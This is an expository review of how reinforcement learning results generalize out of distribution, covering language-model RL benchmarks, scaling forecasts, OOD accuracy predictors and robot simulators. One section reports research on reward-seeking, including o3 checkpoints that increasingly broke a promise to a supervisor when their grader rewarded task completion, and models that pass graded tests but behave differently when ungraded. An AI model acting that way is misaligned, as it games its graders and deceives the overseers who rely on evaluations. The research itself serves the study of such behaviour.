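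The principle does not resolve the complaint about missing information. Irpan and Song point out that even when one policy is optimal everywhere, a policy with the highest possible training reward need not be that one. If no training level has a displaced coin, the reward cannot favor the coin-seeker over the right-runner, and only the biases of the network and algorithm can. This evidence alone therefore does not show that an RL algorithm is defective. But the failure matters just as much to someone deciding whether to rely on an ID score, because the new levels will contain displaced coins whether or not training prepared the agent for them.

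When a test breaks the principle, return may also drop because even the best available policy scores lower. This affects the physics experiments of Packer and colleagues, whose agents could not directly observe constants such as friction. Irpan and Song suggest giving the agent the missing constants, or enough of its recent history to infer them. This makes a better policy possible, but training may not find it. Under new physics, for example, Packer and colleagues' PPO and A2C agents did worse on average with memory than without it.

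## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

A language model receives its task as text, so a tester who changes the rules can state the new rules in the question. The same policy can then be right under both the old and the new rules, as Irpan and Song's principle requires.

Developers use RL mostly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with a known result. The model writes several solutions to each problem. A grader, the program that scores them, gives 1 to a solution with the right final answer and 0 to any other. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the studies below, then compares each solution's reward r_i with the rewards of the others for the same problem:

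$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of five solutions are right, A is about 1.22 for each right one and about −0.82 for each wrong one. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

An ID test uses unseen problems from the same collection as the training problems. An OOD test uses problems that differ in difficulty, subject or type, or that have altered rules. These terms compare the test problems only with the RL training problems, since pretraining already covered much of the web.

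### Training on the test problems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model would gain from training on the test problems themselves. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then scored both on the test problems. Their Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

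where P_test is the accuracy of the copy trained on the test problems and P_train that of the other copy. They measured it for GRPO and for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions. The table gives accuracies in percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. MATH and DeepScaler contain competition problems, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams.

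| Benchmark | Untrained | RL, training problems | RL, test problems | OPG for RL | SFT, training problems | SFT, test problems | OPG for SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 42.00 | 64.20 | 34.58% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 75.36 | 79.04 | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% | 23.51 | 36.76 | 36.04% |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 35.52 | 52.24 | 32.01% |

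For RL, the gap was close to zero on every benchmark. It also stayed below 2% with a second RL algorithm, with a Llama model, and on three more sets of reasoning questions. Chen and colleagues see this as a fault in the benchmarks, because if training on the test problems brings no advantage, a good score on unseen problems is weak evidence of generalization.

The same results can also be read as good ID generalization. The copy trained on MATH's test problems still got 26% of them wrong, so it had not memorized the answers, and the other copy learned the same things equally well from different problems. In CoinRun, the larger network had a similarly tiny gap after training on 16,000 levels. A benchmark with a small gap can also still rank methods, since a better method could score 85% whichever set of problems it trained on.

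Because the OPG divides by total accuracy, it can understate a shortfall in the improvement from training. The 3B version of the model scored 83.02% on GSM8K before RL, 87.04% after RL on the training problems and 87.98% after RL on the test problems. Its OPG is only 1.07%, but RL on the training problems produced about four-fifths as much improvement as RL on the test problems.

The untrained model scored 68.80% on MATH, higher than either SFT copy, so the SFT gap of about 35% reflects a difference in how much training lowered the two copies' scores. The scores also depended strongly on the form of the training solutions. The SFT scores in the table come from solutions with written-out reasoning, and with bare answers the copy trained on MATH's training problems fell to 23.60%. For HeadQA, the published figures for the untrained model and for SFT on the test problems are identical to two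 decimals at both model sizes, which suggests a copying error. If the untrained score is the wrong one, the 23-point gain from RL on that benchmark is wrong too.

None of these comparisons involves a distribution shift. The OPG can show whether a model generalizes to more problems of the same kind, but not whether a better score on those problems predicts a better score on a different distribution.

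### Harder, more distant and altered problems

Chen and colleagues therefore added three stress tests. For the first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted math problems into five levels of difficulty, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the model being tested on each level. On the hardest problems, the 7B copy trained on that level scored 64%, while the copy trained on the easiest level and the untrained model both scored 52%. But the hardest-level copy had trained on the same problems. In a second experiment with held-out problems, it scored 52.5% and the other two scored 50%. Every score in that experiment is a multiple of 2.5 points, which suggests that each level had 40 problems and that the lead was a single problem.

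The copy of the 3B model trained on the easiest level solved 97.5% of the easiest held-out problems and 32.5% of the hardest. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to shallow heuristics. However, the untrained model solved only 22.5% of the hardest problems, so the copy had improved on them. In the first experiment, by contrast, the copy trained on easy problems scored lower than the untrained model, 41% against 43.5%. Neither experiment settles whether RL on easy problems helps with hard ones.

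The second stress test varied how far the test problems were from the training problems. Chen and colleagues used a sentence encoder, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to place 44,785 problems in a space where similar problems lie close together. They trained on 2,000 problems from the middle of one cluster, sorted the rest into five equal bins by distance from the training problems, and drew 80 test problems from each bin. The table shows each trained model's gain over its untrained version, in percentage points.

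| Distance from the training problems | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues call this a performance inversion, in which training for one kind of problem makes the model worse at distant kinds. With 80 problems per bin, though, a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. If training changed the outcome on 15% of the problems in a bin, the standard error of the gain would be about

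$$\sqrt{0.15 / 80} \approx 4.3 \text{ points}$$

so neither loss in the farthest bin is distinguishable from zero. The steady decline is better evidence. Five unrelated numbers would fall in exactly this order only once in 120 times, and the gains did so for both models, though both faced the same problems and so do not count as two independent tests. A reasonable conclusion is that the benefit of RL shrinks with distance and may disappear. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet had a similar effect, with a large gain on ImageNet and small losses on sketches and artistic renditions.

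In the third test, Gemini rewrote problems so that each stated a false rule and required the model being tested to apply it. One problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, then asked for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under that rule the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6, the denominator is −2 and the answer is 3. The model followed the usual order and answered 1. After RL, the 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones, and the 3B model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Three doctoral students examined 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so faulty problems account for little of the drop.

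Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite what they have memorized instead of reasoning. But they don't report how the models scored on the altered problems before RL, so we can't tell whether RL helped or hurt. RL would have improved the 7B model's handling of the new rules if it had scored 35% beforehand, and harmed it if it had scored 50%. The drop might come entirely from pretraining, in which the model read the ordinary order of operations many times. Both trained models kept about 55% of their ordinary accuracy and the larger one stayed ahead, so the ID scores correctly predicted which of the two would do better under the altered rules but greatly overstated how well.

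### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning under the same shift

Many researchers hold that RL transfers better than SFT. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two in an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, testing models with either new written rules or new images. RL generalized to both kinds of change, while models trained with SFT tended to memorize the training rules and struggled with the new images. RL also made the models better at recognizing what was in an image. But the RL runs started from models already trained with SFT, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. The researchers found this initial SFT necessary to stabilize the format of the models' answers.

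A higher OOD score after RL than after SFT does not necessarily show effective robustness, because higher in-distribution accuracy may explain it. Chen and colleagues' 7B model scored 74% on MATH after RL and 42% after SFT, so the RL version would probably score higher on other math problems too.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for an explanation in the training data of models that handle both images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. GRPO already filters its data to some extent, because problems that the model always or never solves have no effect on training, whereas SFT trains on every demonstration. The paper also notes that for relatively small models, SFT on a stronger model's solutions can produce better reasoning than RL. If choosing better demonstrations can close much of the gap, results from SFT on poor demonstrations are weak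 evidence about SFT in general.

SFT can also outperform RL by a wide margin. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with each method on tasks with an automatic checker and scored it on a separate set of hard tasks. The untrained model averaged a reward of 0.311. It averaged 0.314 after 15 steps of GRPO and 0.785 after one pass of SFT through the demonstrations. Fifteen steps is very little RL, as the paper acknowledges, and a longer run might have done better. In this case, the reward during RL training did predict the lack of improvement on the hard tasks. It averaged 0.308 over the first five steps and 0.305 over the last five, so the model had no gains to transfer.

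### Forecasts from held-out reward

Developers of large models want to know early in a run how good the model will become. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) set aside 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000 and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the average pass rate R:

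$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the score the run would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve predicts a run's later ID scores from its earlier ones.

To forecast transfer, one needs a second curve for the OOD score. If both curves have the same C_mid and B, the formula implies that the two scores lie on a straight line:

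$$R_{\text{OOD}} = R_{0,\text{OOD}} + \frac{A_{\text{OOD}} - R_{0,\text{OOD}}}{A_{\text{ID}} - R_{0,\text{ID}}}\,(R_{\text{ID}} - R_{0,\text{ID}})$$

Suppose the ID score can rise from 40% to 70% and the OOD score from 20% to 30%. Each point gained on the ID test then comes with a third of a point on the OOD test, so an ID score of 55% corresponds to an OOD score of 25%. If the OOD curve instead reaches its midpoint after four times as much computation, with B equal to 1, the OOD score is only 22% at an ID score of 55% and reaches 25% at an ID score of 64%. The relation is no longer linear, but the later checkpoint still scores higher on both tests. If the limit A for the OOD score is below its starting value, every ID gain comes with an OOD loss. A curve of this form cannot describe an OOD score that rises and then falls, so a developer who suspects that pattern has to keep measuring the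 OOD score.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits a separate curve to each of five benchmarks, which is more cautious because it doesn't assume that all benchmarks improve together. It trained Qwen3-14B on math problems alone or on math and code, and used scores up to step 200 to extrapolate to step 350. A developer using this method has to run every benchmark of interest during training, because each forecast comes from that benchmark's own earlier scores, not from the held-out training problems.

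The choice of metric can create a false mismatch between tests. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) tracks reward on held-out GSM8K problems every 100 steps, then runs the trained models on eight other math benchmarks, ordered roughly by their distance from GSM8K. It reports both pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@5, the share solved at least once in five attempts. A model that always solves half the problems and never the rest scores 50% on both. A model that has a 30% chance on every problem scores 30% on pass@1 and

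$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

on pass@5. If a study reported pass@1 for the ID test and pass@5 for the OOD test, these two models would change places without any shift at all. Reporting both also helps to separate a real gain in accuracy from answers that have merely become more varied.

In one applied case, ID gains indicated which tasks would gain most OOD. *From Numbers to Judgment* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B to analyze listed European real estate companies, then tested it on new companies, new prompt formats and later reporting periods. Tasks that required judgment gained the most on both the development data and the OOD tests. This compares tasks within a single run of 30 updates, so it doesn't show whether the run with better ID performance, of two runs, would also have better OOD performance. Some questions also required recalling company filings from 2024. A frontier model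 answered 84 to 100% of them, but a model about the size of Qwen3.5-9B could not, so scores on those questions reflected model size, not RL training.

A model's score before RL is not always a reliable guide to its score after RL. Many developers run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first and start RL from the version with the best benchmark score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that SFT on fewer examples, repeated more often, raised accuracy on math benchmarks. After RL, however, the resulting model could perform worse than one whose SFT used more varied examples, even though that model had scored lower before RL. The test problems were the same before and after RL, so even without a distribution shift, the model that scores higher after SFT may be the wrong one to train further, because its score doesn't measure how much it can still learn.

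A reward can also stop measuring the intended skill. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes a run in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The grader was accepting answers that only looked right. A stricter measure on the same problems was enough to catch this without an OOD test, but it would not have caught a model that answered correctly for a reason that holds only while a grader is present.

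### Strategies that satisfy every grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research studied reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They define it as a model's tendency to base its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that pursues the developers' aims behave identically and so get the same scores.

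To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The difference in how often the two copies broke the promise shows how far the model follows the grader:

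$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader rewards completion}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader rewards honesty})$$

The models came from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 points at an early checkpoint (40% and 24%) to 78 points at a late one (87% and 9%). The gap also tended to grow over the run when averaged across 14 coding evaluations in which the grader's preference concerned harmless matters of style, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Preferences between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

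This trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the longer paper on the o3 experiments, explains why the problem may survive more varied training. An agent that runs right in CoinRun loses reward as soon as some training levels have the coin elsewhere, so training can correct this case of goal misgeneralization. A reward-seeker that correctly anticipates each grader loses no reward in a new training environment, because that environment has a grader too. In the earlier two-agent formula, a developer can raise the share of revealing levels, α, but the difference in return on those levels, Δ, stays at zero. The two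 kinds of model behave differently only where the grader is flawed, absent or no longer able to affect anything relevant to the model's goals. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others. For example, it might reason about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its RL training but not in ordinary chat, so test results from one setting may not apply to the other.

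Other work in 2026 studies how such tendencies spread during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor w, which averages 1, and each answer has a trait of strength s. The average strength of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \text{Cov}(w, s)$$

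Training makes rewarded answers more likely, so any trait that tends to accompany them becomes more common, even if the grader never checks for it. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and traits that correlated negatively became less common, although the reward function stayed the same and did not include them.

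Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring such training pressures. The framework is meant to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. *Physics of RL*, a post on the same question, proposes that more diverse RL training makes reward-seeking more likely.

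A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and each environment has a trick that works only there. Every update in that environment makes its trick 2% more common relative to other behavior. A general strategy becomes 0.5% more common with every update in any environment, but it starts out 20 times rarer than each trick. With one environment, the trick grows by a factor of about 400 million and the general strategy by only 147, so the trick dominates. With 20 environments, each trick gets 50 updates and grows by a factor of 2.7. The general strategy still grows by a factor of 147, so it ends up 2.7 times as common as the trick in each environment. *Physics of RL* reports a similar result from a toy model, where reward-seeking could start out rarer and still come to dominate if the training was diverse enough.

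More varied training data usually improved the OOD accuracy of image models, and more varied RL environments should likewise eliminate tricks that work in only one environment. Testing a model in a new environment can confirm that it no longer relies on such a trick. But if a grader also scores that test, a model that has learned to satisfy graders will pass it, and its good OOD score will not predict how it behaves when it is not graded.

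## Choosing methods when the shift is unknown

Developers who do not know how conditions will change after deployment usually choose the method with the best ID score. How far that method's OOD score falls below the best among the candidates depends on how closely ID and OOD scores correlate across them.

### The cost of choosing by ID score

Suppose the ID and OOD scores of k methods follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and express each score in standard deviations from its average. A method with an ID score of x then has an expected OOD score of ρx. For the method that wins the ID test,

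$$\mathbb{E}[\text{OOD score of the ID winner}] = \rho\, m_k$$

where m_k is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Someone who could see the OOD scores would get m_k on average, so choosing by ID score loses (1 − ρ)m_k.

| Methods compared | m_k | ID winner's OOD score at ρ = 0.98 | at ρ = 0.43 | at ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.24 | −0.17 |
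| 10 | 1.54 | 1.51 | 0.66 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.08 | −0.75 |

In Packer and colleagues' comparison, the correlation between ID and OOD scores was 0.98 across all ten methods and 0.43 among the best four, where the method with the highest ID score came third under new physics. If OOD scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing the method with the highest ID score out of ten gives an OOD score 7.5 points above average at the higher correlation and 3.3 points above at the lower one. The best OOD score would be 7.7 points above average. Choosing by ID score beats choosing at random as long as the correlation is positive. If the correlation is negative, choosing by ID score does worse than random, and comparing more methods makes the result even worse.

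Noise weakens the ID test further. Let r be the share of the variance in measured ID scores that comes from real differences between methods. The correlation between the measured ID score and the true OOD score is then only ρ√r. With ρ = 0.9 and r = 0.5, this is 0.64, and the method with the best ID score out of ten has an expected true OOD score 0.98 standard deviations above average, instead of about 1.4. Averaging five runs per method raises r to 0.83 and the expected OOD score to 1.26. If the OOD scores are as noisy as the single-run ID scores, the measured scores will have a correlation of 0.45 even though the underlying correlation is 0.9. A weak correlation in a small RL study may therefore be a reason to run more seeds before giving up on the ID test.

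Repeated tuning on one benchmark also inflates the best setting's score. Suppose 100 settings of an algorithm are equally good and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 100 will score about 5 points too high. Rerunning it with new seeds and levels will remove the excess, but the developer will still have chosen the setting because of noise. Recht and colleagues found little sign of such inflation after a decade of work on ImageNet, but ImageNet has a large test set, and RL scores from a few training runs are much noisier.

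### Holding out values as well as seeds

New seeds vary only what the level generator already varies. If the generator has adjustable parameters, a developer can hold out some of their values from training and test on them. Each agent then gets two scores, one on new seeds with the training values and one on the held-out values.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) uses two such tests from earlier work. In Karel, a set of grid-world puzzles, agents trained on 8-by-8 or 12-by-12 grids and were tested on 100-by-100 grids. In Parking, an agent must drive out of a space between two parked cars, which were 12.0 to 13.5 apart in training and 11.0 to 12.0 apart in the test.

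The method fails when the real change involves something nobody made adjustable. Agents that cope with larger grids may still fail if the walls look different. The reserved values may also be easier or harder for every agent, as in Packer and colleagues' MountainCar task. Training another agent directly on the reserved values gives a rough idea of the score possible there.

A developer who tries ten methods on the reserved values and reports the best result has used the OOD test for selection, so that result is again too high. Avoiding this requires at least two shifted sets, one for choosing a method and one for the final report. The PACS image collection, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A developer could train on photographs and paintings, choose a method on cartoons and report its accuracy on sketches. Rotating the roles gives several such estimates,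 but holding out two styles each time makes the training data less varied.

Choosing a model by its score under one shift helps with another shift only if the two are related. In the formula, ρ then becomes the correlation between scores under the two shifts. Gao and colleagues' average correlations for robot policies are 0.84 between two purely visual shifts and 0.02 between shifts from different groups. With these correlations, the policy that scores best of ten under the first shift would be 1.29 or 0.03 standard deviations above average under the second. The correlations are very uncertain, but a selection set with new colors is clearly a poor substitute for one with new instructions if the instructions will change. Reporting each shifted set separately also helps, because an average can hide subsets on which models with higher ID scores do worse.

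### Testing methods on hidden games

Organizers can also keep whole games secret. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition that added four hidden games to the 16 in Procgen. Teams submitted training code instead of trained agents. The organizers ran the code on each game for 8 million steps, with a limit of two hours on one GPU, and scored the resulting agents on 1,000 random levels. One track allowed only 200 training levels per game, and the other had no limit.

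The agents trained on the hidden games before the test, so the competition measured whether a training method that a team had developed on public games also works on new ones, not whether an agent can play a game it has never seen. Developers choosing an algorithm often want to know this, but the results don't show how the trained agents would behave if a game's generator changed.

The final ranking doesn't test that question cleanly either. It averages all 20 games, so the hidden ones make up only a fifth of the score, down from half in the earlier rounds. The final score was also the best of three trials, which favors methods whose results vary a lot between runs. The organizers evaluated 4,805 submissions over the whole competition. If teams could see how their scores changed between submissions, some may have tuned their code to the hidden games without seeing them.

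The same team won both tracks, but the other places changed considerably. The runner-up with 200 levels came seventh with unlimited levels, and the runner-up with unlimited levels came eighth with 200. The Spearman rank correlation between the tracks was about 0.30 across the ten finalists, or 0.47 with the organizers' baseline, which came last in both. Teams could enter different code in each track, which may explain some of the difference. But both tracks used unchanged generators, so the order of the best teams was unstable before any OOD test.

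Tuning made a large difference. The organizers' baseline used PPO and scored 0.20 in the 200-level track. The runner-up also used PPO, but it added L2 regularization, searched extensively over settings and network sizes, and scored 0.53. When a new algorithm beats an untuned baseline, its lead may come from its own tuning.

### Trying policies in a learned simulator

Building each shifted scene by hand to test a physical robot is slow. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) replaced most of that work with the video model Veo 2. They fine-tuned it on recordings of robots to predict what the robot's four cameras would show after a given sequence of movements.

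A test starts from a photograph of a familiar scene. An image-editing model changes it, for example by adding an unfamiliar object, and another model generates the views from the other three cameras. The policy then chooses movements, the video model predicts the resulting images, and the policy uses those images to choose its next movements. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and marks it as a success or failure.

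To check the predictions, the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran over 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot in familiar and changed scenes. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across these conditions. The simulator was also good for comparing five versions of the policy under new backgrounds and extra toys. With new objects, every version did badly and the simulator's predictions barely differed between them.

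Predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so the method is better suited to ranking than to estimating how often a robot will succeed. The video model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and it had trouble simulating contact between the gripper and small objects. A developer also has to specify each change before simulating it, as with Träuble and colleagues' encoder test. Because the video model is a trained network, its predictions may become unreliable in the most unusual scenes, where real trials would be most informative.

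The videos showed one cause of failure that a success rate would not have shown. When the instruction named an unfamiliar object, the policy often reached for a familiar one. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Agreement-on-the-Line* turns the match between the agreement line and the accuracy line into a procedure for estimating OOD accuracy. Its inputs are several networks, labeled ID examples and unlabeled OOD examples. The developer measures how often each pair of networks gives the same answer on each set, and fits

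$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

The simple version of the method applies the same a and b to each network's ID accuracy. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 88% of ID examples and 75% of OOD examples, and another pair agrees on 94% and 84%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope a of about 0.84 and an intercept b of about −0.32. A network with 92% ID accuracy should then have an OOD accuracy of about 81%.

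This version estimates how far accuracy will fall, but it ranks the networks in the same order as their ID scores because the line slopes upward. The fit also helps in judging whether to trust that ranking, since the agreement points usually scatter when the accuracy points do.

A second version uses each network's own agreement with the others, so it can change the order. For networks h and h′, let A be accuracy and G their agreement, both on the probit scale. If both lines have the same slope and intercept, then

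$$\frac{A_{\text{OOD}}(h) + A_{\text{OOD}}(h')}{2} = G_{\text{OOD}} + a\left(\frac{A_{\text{ID}}(h) + A_{\text{ID}}(h')}{2} - G_{\text{ID}}\right)$$

The developer can measure every term on the right-hand side without OOD labels. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so with at least three networks the developer can solve for every OOD accuracy. Saved checkpoints of a single network can replace separately trained networks, though the estimates then have somewhat larger errors.

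The average error of the second version was 1.1 percentage points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, 1.3 on satellite images and 2.1 on the rebuilt ImageNet test. It was about 5 points on the wildlife photographs and on Camelyon17's tissue images, where the agreement points did not lie on a line either, so a developer would have had some warning. A developer would have had no such warning on CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, because the agreement line fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. But its slope was 0.84 while the accuracy line's was 0.77, and the average error was 3.9 points.

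Spurious cues cause a more serious failure. Suppose two classifiers choose between two classes. On the same half of the cases, both follow a cue that is right 95% of the time ID and 20% OOD. On the other half, each is right 80% of the time in both settings, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on all of the first half and 68% of the second, so their overall agreement is 84% both ID and OOD. If every pair behaves this way, the method predicts no drop, even though accuracy falls from 87.5% to 50%. Liang and colleagues found such overestimates of accuracy in their three datasets with spurious cues, while the agreement and accuracy curves almost coincided in the three datasets without such cues.

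### Which predictors hold up

Researchers have proposed many other methods for predicting OOD accuracy without OOD labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models on a dataset by computing Spearman's rank correlation between the method's scores and the models' true OOD accuracy.

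The table includes four of the predictors. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID examples above it equals the model's ID accuracy, then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD examples above the same threshold. COTT compares a model's predicted labels on OOD examples with the mix of true labels in the ID data. Dispersion measures how far apart the predicted classes are in the model's internal features.

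| OOD test | Agreement | ATC | COTT | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Satellite images | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Waterbirds photographed on land | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.88 | 0.48 |
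| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 0.78 |

The predictors that worked best on corrupted and rebuilt test sets were among the worst on the X-rays. Dispersion did well on the X-rays and tissue images, but its correlation was −0.85 on a set of online comments. A developer would need to know what kind of shift to expect before choosing a predictor, and in that case could often build a small OOD test instead.

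Yu and colleagues suspected that spurious cues caused the failures on the X-rays and the other tests of rare groups. To test this, they ran five predictors separately on each object class in PACS, which also divides the data into groups but has no strong spurious cue. Agreement had rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92. This supports their explanation, although PACS also differs from the other datasets in ways unrelated to the cue.

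The ten predictors did not include plain ID accuracy, which takes no extra work to measure. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other predictors across 48 models on PACS. Its rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for agreement and 0.58 for ATC. Agreement and ATC both use unlabeled images from the new source, but neither predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did.

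Banerjee and colleagues' predictor reached a rank correlation of 0.88 without any data from the new source. For each class in each training domain, it extracts a circuit, meaning the connections inside the network that drive the prediction. The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. The method needs several training domains, since with only one the rank correlation was about 0.4 to 0.5. Banerjee and colleagues assume that a higher score goes with higher OOD accuracy, which they support with experiments but do not prove. When cartoons were the new source, the best model was among the top five by this score and the top seven by ID accuracy, so someone testing the top-ranked models on labeled cartoons would have needed two fewer tests with the score.

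In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blended a classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a broadly trained model, giving more weight to whichever was more confident, and used the blend in place of the missing labels. Over 18 test sets, the estimated error rate was off by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for COTT and 14.9 for a method based on disagreement between models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the blend is not consistently the best method; it was best on only six of the 18 sets. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised the average error only to 8.1 points, slightly better than ATC's 8.5, so much of the estimate's accuracy does not depend on CLIP's knowledge.

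Choosing a checkpoint within one training run may be easier. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) measured the complexity of graphs linking ID images that lie close together in a network's features. Across checkpoints, complexity had a rank correlation of −0.88 with OOD accuracy on CIFAR-type shifts. Two simpler measures had slightly stronger correlations: how unevenly the features spread across directions (0.93) and their average size (−0.91). However, while OOD accuracy is rising, almost any measure that changes steadily during training will correlate with it, so a run in which OOD accuracy peaks and then falls would be a harder test.

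All of these predictor studies used classifiers. In RL, two agents could agree on every screen that one of them reaches but disagree on the screens that the other reaches.

### When the credit goes to the wrong cause

OOD tests can also mislead when the methods being compared differ in several ways. Several influential studies reported that programmatic policies, which are short readable programs, generalize better than neural networks. Rajabpour and colleagues repeated three of the comparisons and found that much of the advantage came from other differences in training.

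In the racing simulator TORCS, neural drivers had been faster than the programs on the training tracks but had crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs were safer because they drove more slowly. The reward at each moment was

$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the center line. They lowered β from 1 to 0.5, which halves the reward for forward speed but keeps the penalties for drifting. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, with the share of cautious drivers that finished each new track.

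| Track | Program | Neural, original reward | Neural, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

Choosing by lap time on the training tracks would have selected the drivers that crashed everywhere else. Based on the original OOD results, one would have chosen programs, even though changing the reward was enough to get most neural drivers around the new tracks. But training the cautious drivers was unreliable, since only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. The percentages cover only the drivers that did.

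In Karel, the programs had received only the cells next to the agent, while one of the neural baselines had received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the nearby cells and its own last action. This network scored perfectly on the 100 by 100 grids in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two. In the maze task, the programs and both networks scored perfectly on small mazes, so the ID score could have helped little in choosing among them. On large mazes, the network with the whole grid scored zero, while the programs and the new network still scored perfectly.

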